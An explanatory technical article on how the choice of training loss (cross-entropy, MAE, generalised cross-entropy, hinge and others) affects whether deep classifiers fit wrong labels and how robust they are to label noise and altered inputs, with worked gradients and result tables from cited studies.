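# Training Loss, Incomplete Fitting and the Noise Robustness of Deep Classifiers

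## Training loss, training error and two kinds of noise

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers, which learns from a training set of inputs, each with a label that names its class. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. Large networks can bring this loss almost to zero. By then they reproduce every label in the set, including incorrect ones, such as when an annotator labeled a truck as a car.

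Some training methods do not fit the training data completely, and the resulting classifiers often cope better with wrong labels and distorted inputs. Janocha and Czarnecki (2017), in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, compared twelve loss functions and noticed that those that could not bring training error to zero were often robust to noise. Whether one causes the other is hard to settle, partly because both "fitting" and "noise" have several meanings.

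### From scores to a loss

For each input, the network outputs one number per class, called a score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat.

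A loss function takes this output and the label and returns a number, larger for a worse match. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. As Toner (2025) explains in *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels*, its slope is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change to the parameters almost never flips a prediction. The slope therefore doesn't show which way to change the parameters, so practitioners minimise a substitute. The table gives four common substitutes and their values for the scores above, where p is the label probability (the probability the network assigns to the label given in the training set).

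| Loss | Formula | Label is "cat" | Label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | −log p | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| Squared error | (1 − p)² plus the squares of the other probabilities | 0.180 | 1.021 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 1 − p | 0.335 | 0.755 |
| Hinge | sum over classes of max(0, ½ − s·z), where z is the score and s is +1 for the labelled class, −1 for the others | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Toner writes MAE as 2(1 − p), but the factor of two doesn't change which classifier is best. The hinge formula is the one Janocha and Czarnecki use. It applies directly to the scores and is exactly zero once the labelled class scores at least ½ and every other class scores −½ or less. As p approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, whereas MAE without the factor of two never exceeds 1 and squared error never exceeds 2. Much of the work on robust losses depends on this difference between bounded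 and unbounded losses.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss by computing its slope with respect to every parameter, moving each parameter a little way downhill, and repeating. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples each time. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, a form used in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020). In the example with the label "cat", this gives −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a downhill step raises the cat score and lowers the other two. With the label "dog", the entry for dog is −0.755, so the step pushes the dog score up much more strongly.

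### Zero error with a loss above zero

Training loss is the average value of the loss function over the training set, computed with the given labels. Training error is the share of training examples for which the classifier predicts a label other than the given one.

Suppose a training set has three images, labelled cat, dog and horse, and a network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.665 each time. Every prediction matches its label, so the training error is zero, but the cross-entropy training loss is 0.408. Multiplying all the scores by five raises the label probability to 0.993 and lowers the loss to about 0.007 without changing any prediction. Softmax never outputs exactly 1 for finite scores, so cross-entropy can always fall further, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the scores long after the training error reaches zero. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need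 Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, argue that this late phase makes a network overconfident and worsens its results on new data.

"Not fitting perfectly" can therefore describe quite different situations. Imagine 50,000 training images, 20,000 of them with wrong labels.

The network may interpolate the training set, predicting all 50,000 given labels, including the wrong ones, and still have a loss above zero because it is not fully confident in its predictions. Training with a loss floor, a value below which the loss is not allowed to fall, can produce this result. Ishida and colleagues point out that a network can still memorise the whole set if the floor is low enough.

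The network may instead predict the 30,000 correct labels and none of the 20,000 wrong ones. Its training error is then 40%, which is the desired result, because it has learned the classes without fitting the mistakes.

The network may also fail to fit some correct labels, for instance 5,000 of the 30,000, because the loss or the training schedule was inadequate for learning the harder images. This underfitting lowers accuracy whether or not the network fits the wrong labels.

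Training error alone does not distinguish the last two cases. A training error of 40% could mean that the network misses 20,000 wrong labels, or that it misses 10,000 wrong labels and 10,000 correct ones. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to know the true labels and count missed wrong labels and missed correct labels separately, as Liu and colleagues do.

### Wrong labels in the training set

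Label noise means wrong labels in the training set, and the noise rate η (eta) is the share of labels that are wrong. Under symmetric noise with K classes, a label is wrong with probability η, and each of the K − 1 other classes is equally likely to replace the true one. Asymmetric noise makes particular confusions more likely, such as mistaking a truck for an automobile. Under both, the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, so a K-by-K table of probabilities, the transition matrix, describes the noise completely. Under input-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the input itself, so a blurred or unusual truck is more likely to get the wrong label than a clear one. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, point out that the simpler assumptions often fail in practice for this reason.

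Toner adds a category that overlaps with these. Noise is class-preserving if it leaves the most likely class unchanged at every input. When each input determines its true class, symmetric noise is class-preserving as long as 1 − η is greater than η/(K − 1), which for ten classes allows any noise rate below 90%. If all mislabeled examples from a class get the same wrong label, the limit is 50%.

On a noisy set, a perfect classifier does not have a training error of zero. It disagrees with exactly the labels that are wrong, so its training error is η. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, derive the general relation for two classes and noise that strikes every example at the same rate. Let R be the classifier's error against the true labels. It disagrees with the given label either when it is right and the label is wrong, which happens a share η(1 − R) of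 the time, or when it is wrong and the label is right, a share (1 − η)R. The sum is

noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)R.

The noisy error is η when R = 0, and 0.26 when η = 0.2 and R = 0.1. As long as η is below one half, ranking classifiers by noisy error gives the same order as ranking them by true error.

The formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of which labels were flipped. A network trained on those labels violates this assumption, so its training error can fall below η. If its training error reaches zero on a set with 40% wrong labels, the network misclassifies 40% of its training images.

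Researchers measure robustness to label noise by training on the noisy labels and reporting clean accuracy, the accuracy on test data with correct labels and unaltered inputs. The moment of measurement matters, because clean accuracy often rises early in training and falls later, so a figure from the best point can look much better than one from the end. Most experiments use a handful of test sets:

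- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training, and researchers flip some of the training labels by a rule of their choosing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class.
- CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, together CIFAR-N, pair the same training images with labels from paid workers, errors included.
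- WebVision contains more than 2.4 million images that its makers collected from Google and Flickr by searching for the 1,000 concepts of ImageNet, the standard large image benchmark.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2021) introduced CIFAR-N, for which three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The labels are wrong 9.03% of the time when chosen by majority vote, about 18% when taken from a single worker, and 40.21% in a deliberately bad set that uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one. The fine-grained labels of CIFAR-100N are wrong 40.20% of the time. The workers' mistakes depended on the image and were concentrated in certain pairs of classes. Workers confused trucks and automobiles at rates of about 25 to 30%, far above most other pairs. Because the true labels are known, CIFAR-N allows the separate counts that WebVision does not, since *WebVision Database*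 (2017) took its images straight from web searches.

How hard a noisy dataset is to learn from depends on more than its noise rate. Islam and colleagues created label noise by degrading images, for example with blur or fog, and having a pool of classifiers label them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways that did not appear at comparable rates of noise from unreliable annotators.

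### Altered inputs

Input noise changes the image but not the label. It matters mostly after training, when the classifier's inputs differ a little from those it was trained on. Random input noise includes Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel, and the corruptions in standard robustness benchmarks, such as motion blur, frost or heavy compression, each at several levels of severity. Researchers measure robustness by plotting accuracy against noise strength. Janocha and Czarnecki added Gaussian noise of increasing variance to MNIST images of handwritten digits and measured how fast accuracy fell. They used the training images, so their curves show how well a network classifies noisy versions of images it has already learned, and are less informative about its performance on new digits.

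Adversarial input noise is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error. A common definition allows each pixel to change by at most a set amount r. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) calls an input critical if some change within this limit alters the prediction, and measures the share of critical inputs. This definition ignores the true label, so it captures sensitivity whether or not the original prediction was right. The more usual measure, adversarial accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Both measures depend on a search for harmful changes. The search can miss changes that exist, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

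### Memorising random labels

Much of the modern interest in fitting and noise comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives. When trained on the true labels, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, with more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy reached 95.20%. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

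They also tried intermediate levels, giving each label a set probability of being replaced by a class drawn at random from all ten. The draw can return the true class, so replacing 40% of labels makes only about 36% of all labels wrong. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corruption grew. At moderate levels, a network can therefore memorise every wrong label and still learn much of the real pattern.

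In the classical explanation, a learning method generalises when the set of functions it can produce is limited. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if this set were simple, networks trained on random labels would have high training error, and they do not. The usual remedies against overfitting did not remove the problem. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, stopped the network AlexNet from fitting random labels but did not stop Inception.

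### Correct labels usually come first

A network that can memorise any data still learns some examples sooner than others. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass through the data from 100 different random starting points. On real images, the network classified many examples correctly in every run, or incorrectly in every run. On random data, examples differed much less in how often the network classified them correctly. They interpret this to mean that the network first learns patterns that many examples share, and mislabelled examples mostly do not share any.

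Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it later switched to predicting their wrong labels.

The slope formula explains the turn. At the start, the network is about equally unsure of every example, so each one pushes on the parameters with similar force and the correctly labelled majority sets the overall direction. As the network learns, probability minus label shrinks towards zero for the correctly labelled examples but grows in size for the mislabelled ones. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.993, the image pushes on the dog score with a force of nearly 1. Eventually the mislabelled examples dominate the updates. Liu and colleagues prove that this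 happens even in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, provided the clouds are tight enough and the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, prove a similar result for a small two-layer convolutional network on simplified data. At the end of an early stage of training, the network assigns every training example its true class, even the mislabelled ones, so its training error equals the share of wrong labels. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the network fits a constant share of the wrong labels and its test error stays above a fixed level. The test data in this theorem reuse noise patterns from the training inputs, which makes memorisation increase test error more than it would on entirely fresh data.

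The same order seems to hold for human labelling errors. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10N the network's confidence at first rises fastest for the true class, whether or not the image is labelled correctly. This is only a tendency, and it depends on most labels being correct.

Liu and Lu (2026) report a clear exception in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113 with some of the answers wrong, using full-batch training, which computes each step from the whole training set. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones under several optimisers, and a three-layer network on MNIST did the same early in training. They suggest that in full-batch training a wrongly labelled example can influence training more than a correctly labelled one. A rule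 like modular addition is also hard for a network to learn at first, because neighbouring inputs have different answers, but that would not explain the MNIST result.

The same experiments suggest that memorised errors don't necessarily push out what a network has learned. With 80% of the training answers wrong, a network's raw outputs were badly corrupted. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy was nearly perfect. The network had learned the addition rule, but the discarded parts of the weights, which fitted the wrong answers, had distorted its outputs.

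## How classifiers trained with different losses compare under noise

Two classifiers trained on the same noisy data can differ widely in accuracy if they minimise different losses. Toner trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with MAE, raising symmetric label noise from 0 to 25% in five-point steps. After 150 epochs (passes through the training set), 25% noise had lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points with cross-entropy and about 3 with MAE. On MNIST, with up to 60% noise, accuracy again fell a lot with cross-entropy and hardly at all with MAE.

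Toner also trained an "oracle", a cross-entropy classifier that skips every mislabelled image. Any accuracy the oracle loses as noise rises comes from having fewer correct labels, so the accuracy gap between it and ordinary cross-entropy is the damage from the wrong labels. The plots show only test accuracy, so they can't confirm that the MAE classifier left the wrong labels unfitted, which a link between robustness and incomplete fitting would require.

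### Twelve losses on the same networks

Janocha and Czarnecki came closer to testing that link. They tested their twelve losses under both kinds of noise and also checked which ones could drive training error to zero.

For that check they used two artificial problems in which points on a square belong to one of four classes, arranged as a checkerboard of 64 tiles or as interlocking spirals. Each problem had 800 training points. The networks had up to five hidden layers of 200 units and trained for 60,000 steps. With five hidden layers the losses split into two groups. Cross-entropy, its square, squared error (on the scores or on the probabilities), three versions of the hinge loss and a variant of cross-entropy called Cauchy-Schwarz divergence could all fit the training points. Four losses struggled to reach zero error:

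- MAE, which Janocha and Czarnecki call the expectation loss
- Chebyshev loss, the largest gap between any predicted probability and its target
- Tanimoto loss, −p/(S + 1 − p), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities
- absolute error applied to the raw scores instead of the probabilities

The split was less clear with three hidden layers and disappeared with one. It reappeared on 800 random points with random labels, which a network can only memorise because there is no pattern to learn.

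Only three of these four losses are distinct, because Chebyshev loss is half of MAE. With softmax, the probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, so the largest gap is always 1 − p, while MAE is 2(1 − p). The MNIST curves for the two losses overlap almost perfectly.

Janocha and Czarnecki ran their noise tests on MNIST, using networks with up to five hidden layers of 512 units. They trained each network for 100,000 steps with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each step and makes memorising harder. They ran the Gaussian-noise test on these networks. In a separate experiment, they changed a growing share of the training labels and tracked test accuracy. They present the results only as curves, so the ranking below follows their description of the deeper networks.

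| Loss | Could fit the artificial data | Under noise on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (and Chebyshev) | no | very robust to both kinds |
| Tanimoto | no | extremely good with wrong labels |
| Absolute error on raw scores | no | never learned MNIST (about 20% accuracy) |
| Squared error on probabilities | yes | very robust to both kinds |
| Hinge losses | yes | better than cross-entropy, usually slightly behind MAE on input noise |
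| Cross-entropy | yes | behind MAE, squared error and hinge |

They claim only that the inability to reduce training error to zero "is often correlated with robustness to various types of noise", adding in brackets "despite not underfitting the data".

The table shows that incomplete fitting and noise robustness often occur together, but not always. Squared error on probabilities and the hinge losses could fit everything and still did better than cross-entropy under noise. Absolute error on raw scores could not fit the data and was useless, because its slope has the same size however close a score is to its target, so the network keeps overshooting. Only MAE and Tanimoto support the correlation. The fitting test also used artificial points, while the noise tests used digits. The label-noise curves give only test accuracy, so they don't show how many wrong MNIST labels each network fitted.

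The remark about underfitting holds for MNIST but less clearly elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and correct labels, MAE learned much more slowly than cross-entropy and did significantly worse, but Janocha and Czarnecki did not test noise on that dataset. Depth also mattered. In linear models, cross-entropy resisted wrong labels better than the hinge losses.

They explain the robustness of MAE without mentioning fitting. Minimising MAE maximises the average label probability over the training set, whereas minimising cross-entropy maximises the product of the label probabilities. If nine images have a label probability of 0.9 and a tenth, mislabelled image has 0.01, the average is 0.811 and the product is about 0.0039. Lowering the mislabelled image's probability to 0.001 reduces the average only to 0.810 but makes the product ten times smaller. A single bad label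 therefore affects a network trained with cross-entropy much more than one trained with MAE.

### Wrong labels on images and text

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, compared cross-entropy, squared error and MAE on two image datasets and four text datasets, averaging each result over six runs. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data, first after training with correct labels and then with 60% symmetric label noise (30% for the IMDB film reviews, which have only two classes).

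| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 → 58.9 | 99.2 → 97.7 | 99.2 → 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1 → 30.8 | 80.7 → 52.6 | 78.1 → 53.3 |
| RCV1 news stories | 91.3 → 79.1 | 90.1 → 86.8 | 87.3 → 86.4 |
| IMDB reviews | 88.1 → 64.7 | 88.2 → 65.1 | 88.1 → 73.5 |
| Reuters newswire | 78.4 → 46.7 | 79.2 → 40.8 | 80.8 → 63.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80.1 → 64.4 | 80.0 → 63.5 | 78.9 → 73.2 |

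MAE beat cross-entropy under heavy noise on all six datasets. Ghosh and colleagues place squared error between the two, which matches the results on the image datasets and RCV1. Squared error did about as badly as cross-entropy on two of the other three text datasets, and clearly worse on the third, Reuters newswire.

*Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) reports results for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100, a harder image task than MNIST, with a growing share of labels replaced at random. With cross-entropy, accuracy fell from 68.2% with no labels replaced to 54.5% with 40% replaced and 20.3% with 80% replaced. With squared error, it fell from 67.8% to 56.0% and then 15.4%. Squared error's good results on MNIST therefore don't reliably carry over to other data, even though squared error, like MAE, has an upper limit.

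The gap between cross-entropy and MAE depends partly on what else in training discourages memorisation, such as dropout. Ghosh and colleagues used dropout in nearly all their networks and observed that higher rates made cross-entropy less sensitive to wrong labels. Networks trained with MAE on MNIST kept almost the same accuracy without dropout.

### When MAE fails to learn

In the CIFAR-100 experiment above, MAE stayed at 1% accuracy, the same as random guessing, at every noise level, including zero. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) reports a less extreme failure on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images. MAE's test accuracy peaked at 38.29% over 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven.

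Results for MAE on CIFAR-10 conflict. Ghosh and colleagues reached 78.1% with MAE on correct labels, the same as with cross-entropy. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, trained a small convolutional network for 250 epochs and got 67.8% with cross-entropy but 10.0% with MAE, which is chance level for ten classes. MAE stayed near 10% when they added wrong labels, at every noise rate up to 50%. Both networks had a few convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 512 units, but they differed in dropout, number of convolutional layers and optimiser. It is unclear from these results which difference mattered. MAE has a very small gradient on examples that the network gets badly wrong, so small changes in the set-up may determine whether the network starts to learn.

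Jana and Ghosh also tested generalised cross-entropy (GCE), the loss (1 − p^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals MAE at q = 1. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, GCE with q = 0.7 scored 87.6% with correct labels and 83.4% with half the labels wrong. Cross-entropy fell from 88.9% to about 62%, and MAE from 79.4% to 71.8%. On CIFAR-10 the best value of q depended on the noise. GCE with q = 0.5 scored 64.7% at 10% noise and 36.8% at 50% noise, while q = 0.7 scored 55.3% and 40.7%. The setting nearer to MAE lost less accuracy as noise increased, but was less accurate at low noise.

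Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, compared nine losses by training a small vision transformer with each for 30 epochs, with up to 40% of the training labels flipped. On MNIST, the most stable losses were GCE and their own S-divergence loss, which belongs to a two-parameter family that has cross-entropy as a limiting case. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples, most of the losses kept a steady accuracy at every noise rate, but MAE fell from 78.50% with correct labels to 48.76% with 10% of them wrong, then partly recovered at higher noise rates.

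Fitting wrong labels should do more damage as their number grows. A drop at 10% noise that shrinks at higher rates looks more like training that sometimes fails, as it did for Jana and Ghosh on CIFAR-10. The steady results of most other losses on PathMNIST are also hard to interpret. Whatever the loss, the network may have learned the tissue types without fitting the wrong labels because 30 epochs were too few to memorise them. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the steadiness to a ceiling effect on a strongly structured dataset, but they don't report training accuracy, which could settle the matter.

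Some of the losses produced classifiers that predicted the same class for every image. In the skin-image dataset DermaMNIST, the largest class contains 66.88% of the images, and MAE scored exactly 66.88% on correct labels. GCE scored 66.93%, and Majumdar and colleagues mark it as a constant predictor too. Wrong labels don't lower such a classifier's accuracy unless they change the class it predicts, so its accuracy curve is flat and it can look perfectly robust. Majumdar and colleagues leave constant predictors out of their noise plots to avoid this false impression, so each plot compares only the losses that trained successfully.

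### Altered images

Majumdar and colleagues also attacked the same classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a fixed small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. They used cross-entropy to compute the shifts for every classifier, regardless of its training loss, and tried shifts of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. At the largest shift, GCE had the highest accuracy on MNIST, followed by the S-divergence loss with 80.63%. On PathMNIST, accuracy collapsed for every loss, including those that had been steady under wrong labels. They conclude that a robust loss does not protect against adversarial changes unless the classifier is also trained on attacked images. FGSM takes only one step, so even the MNIST result may be too favourable, and they say that stronger attacks still need to be tested.

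Jana and Ghosh trained classifiers on correctly labeled adversarial MNIST images, which they generated by attacking a separate small network. Cross-entropy and MAE performed similarly after training on FGSM images. Cross-entropy scored 97.8% on altered test images and 90.7% on unaltered ones, and MAE scored 97.4% and 90.0%. After training on images from a stronger multi-step attack, cross-entropy scored 65.2% on unaltered images and MAE scored 60.1%. Because the attacks targeted another network, these figures measure how well a classifier learns from altered images with each loss, not how well it would withstand an attack aimed at it.

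MAE's advantage under wrong labels did not carry over to this test, although Janocha and Czarnecki had found MAE robust to Gaussian noise on MNIST. Robustness to random noise and robustness to deliberately chosen changes may require different properties. The theoretical arguments about squared error under adversarial changes have little to do with wrong labels.

### Whether the networks fitted the wrong labels

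Clean accuracy does not show how much of the training set a network has fitted. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network with MAE on MNIST with 60% of the labels wrong, and it reached 98% clean accuracy. The network would match about 39% of the given labels if it had ignored the wrong ones (98% of the correct 40%, plus a few accidental matches), and all of the given labels if it had memorised the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise wrong labels and still have good clean accuracy, so only training accuracy can distinguish the two cases.

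| Study | Noise tested | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Janocha and Czarnecki | labels and Gaussian input noise | for artificial data and correctly labelled MNIST, not for MNIST with wrong labels |
| Ghosh and colleagues | labels | curves for cross-entropy and MAE on MNIST and RCV1; the discussion covers test accuracy |
| Toner | labels | none for the cross-entropy and MAE comparison |
| Jana and Ghosh | labels and adversarial training images | none |
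| Majumdar and colleagues | labels and FGSM | none |

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracks the training accuracy of a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. At every noise rate, the network eventually fit nearly all the given labels, and its clean accuracy was lower when more labels were wrong. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can fit wrong labels, but it does not compare losses.

Accuracy at the end of training can also mislead because networks learn faster with some losses than with others. MAE learns slowly, and these studies mostly train every loss for the same number of steps. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) tracks test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100N for GCE and for a combination of two other robust losses. In both cases, accuracy rises quickly at first, then levels off or declines as the network gradually fits the wrong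 labels. A slow loss can therefore look robust because training stopped before the network fit the wrong labels, and a comparison at a single number of epochs doesn't show whether the network would have fit them with more training.

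## How the loss decides which training examples get fitted

The loss affects how strongly each training example influences the network. Calculating this influence shows why MAE resists wrong labels and why it can fail to learn.

### The gradient on the labelled class's score

Gradient descent changes each parameter according to the product of two factors, how the loss changes with the scores and how the scores change with that parameter. The second factor depends only on the network, so the choice of loss affects the update only through the first.

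For a loss that depends only on the label probability p, the first factor splits again. One part is the slope of the loss with respect to p. The other is the slope of p with respect to the score of the labelled class, which softmax fixes at p(1 − p). The slopes with respect to p are

- −1/p for cross-entropy, −log p
- −1 for MAE, 1 − p
- −p^(q−1) for GCE, (1 − p^q)/q

Multiplying each loss's derivative with respect to p by p(1 − p) gives the gradient on the labelled class's score. This gradient is always negative, so raising the score lowers the loss. Its size is 1 − p for cross-entropy, p(1 − p) for MAE and p^q(1 − p) for GCE.

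The scores of the other classes move the opposite way, each in proportion to its own probability, and their gradients add up to the same size as the labelled class's gradient. These proportions are identical for all three losses, so MAE's gradient is cross-entropy's multiplied by p, and GCE's is cross-entropy's multiplied by p^q. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, show that many robust losses move the scores in the same direction for a given example and differ only in the weight they give it.

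| Label probability p | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The three losses have nearly equal gradients on examples whose label the network already gives a high probability p, but very different ones when p is low. At p = 0.01, the cross-entropy gradient is 100 times as large as MAE's and 25 times as large as that of GCE with q = 0.7. MAE's gradient is largest at p = 0.5, and GCE's at about p = 0.41.

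Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label of one image in a batch and 0.01 to the label of another. The second image has about ten times as much influence as the first under cross-entropy, but about a ninth as much under MAE.

### Which labels the network fits

A low label probability can indicate that the label is wrong or that the image is an unusual example of its class. At the start of training it indicates neither, because the network's outputs are arbitrary. Later it becomes a fairly good sign of a wrong label, because networks usually learn the correct labels first. In *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) tracked label probabilities on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, and found lower values for the mislabelled images under all three losses they compared.

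Late in training, cross-entropy therefore has its largest gradients on the mislabelled images. For the cat photograph labelled "dog" in the first section, the gradient on the dog score is nearly 1 with cross-entropy but only 0.0067 with MAE. MAE's gradient is so small that the network can leave the wrong label unfitted indefinitely.

The paper that introduced GCE explained MAE's robustness differently, arguing that MAE treats all examples equally because its slope with respect to p is always −1. In *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) point out that this equal treatment applies only to the gradient with respect to p. MAE's gradient with respect to the scores, which are the inputs to the softmax, is largest for examples with a label probability near 0.5.

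They also trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and counted the fitted labels separately for mislabelled and correctly labelled images, which most comparisons of losses don't do. The fourth column below combines the two counts.

| Loss | Wrong labels fitted | Correct labels fitted | All given labels fitted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.0% | 96.2% | 87.7% | 63.3% |
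| MAE | 8.1% | 74.3% | 47.8% | 66.9% |
| IMAE | 6.5% | 93.1% | 58.5% | 81.5% |

A network that learned every correct label and no wrong ones would fit 60% of the given labels. Training with cross-entropy fitted well over 60%. Training with MAE fitted less than 60%, leaving more than 90% of the wrong labels unfitted but also about a quarter of the correct ones. Underfitting the correct labels cancelled most of the benefit of not fitting the wrong ones, and MAE beat cross-entropy by only 3.6 points of clean accuracy.

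Wang and colleagues propose a modification called IMAE, which sets each example's weight to e^(8p(1 − p)). This weight still peaks at p = 0.5. They argue that MAE underfits because its weights vary too little between examples, and that the exponential corrects this. Ou and Zhang object to this kind of explanation because MAE also underfits when every label is correct, so a failure to separate right labels from wrong ones can't be why it underfits.

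IMAE may also fit more correct labels because examples with a low label probability keep a useful share of the weight. MAE's weight at p = 0.5 is about 25 times its weight at p = 0.01, while for IMAE the ratio is only about 7. The IMAE loss has no upper limit as p approaches zero, so in this experiment a loss did not need to be bounded to resist wrong labels.

Ou and Zhang give another reason why the gap between right and wrong labels widens during training. The probability the network assigns to an image's label rises sooner when the label is correct. If the loss gives more weight to images with higher label probabilities, each rise increases the image's weight, and the network fits it even faster. Updates from correctly labelled images also often lower the probability of a wrong label, and the loss then gives that label even less weight. The effect depends on the rest of the training set-up,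 including the learning-rate schedule.

### Why ordinary gradient clipping is not enough

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that standard gradient clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels, even though it limits the large gradients that implausible labels can produce. This kind of clipping is commonly used to keep training stable, and it shrinks the gradient for a training step to a chosen limit whenever the gradient is longer than that limit. They also prove that a slightly different kind of clipping does protect against wrong labels.

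Menon and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with two classes that learns from one example at a time. In that setting, clipping has nearly the same effect as using a loss that is unchanged for plausible labels and linear in the score for implausible ones. The gradient of the linear part stays at the cap, so with a cap of 0.5, labels with p = 0.01 and p = 0.000001 both have a gradient of 0.5. The loss still grows without limit, and a wrong label never loses its influence. They prove that for any such cap there is a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which symmetric label noise makes the linear classifier with the lowest loss no better than guessing.

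The modified method clips an earlier quantity, the slope of the loss with respect to p. For cross-entropy this slope has size 1/p, so a cap of τ (tau) takes effect once p falls to 1/τ. The resulting loss has two parts:

- −log p when p is above 1/τ
- log τ + 1 − τp when p is 1/τ or less

The second part is linear in p, so it equals τ times MAE plus a constant. Its gradient through the softmax is τp(1 − p), which approaches zero as the label's probability p falls. With τ = 10, the gradient matches cross-entropy's down to p = 0.1, then drops to 0.099 at p = 0.01 and 0.010 at p = 0.001. The loss never exceeds log 10 + 1, or about 3.3.

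Menon and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment with a single input number, placing 50 mislabelled outliers among 10,000 ordinary points. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, describe a version in which the ordinary points lie around 1 and −1 and the outliers around 200 and −200. In a linear classifier, a point's effect on the parameter is proportional to its distance from zero, so 50 points at a distance of 200 can offset 10,000 points at a distance of 1. With both the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and its clipped version, the best parameter moved to zero, where the classifier can't separate the classes. With the partly linear loss, the best parameter barely changed, because the model gave the outliers' labels probabilities so close to zero that their gradients vanished.

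The proof covers a worst case, and deep networks usually train on batches. Clipping then shrinks the whole batch's gradient by one factor, so correctly and incorrectly labelled examples in the batch keep the relative influence that cross-entropy gave them. Menon and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric label noise. Clean accuracy was 40.6% with cross-entropy, 44.2% with ordinary clipping and 72.2% with the partly linear loss (τ = 2).

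The replication confirmed the partly linear result, with 73.2% accuracy, but ordinary clipping did much better than in the original, at 67.6% against 44.0% for plain cross-entropy. On correct labels, clipping lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 89.3%. A tight cap also makes the training steps smaller, so clipping may help only by slowing the memorisation of wrong labels. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

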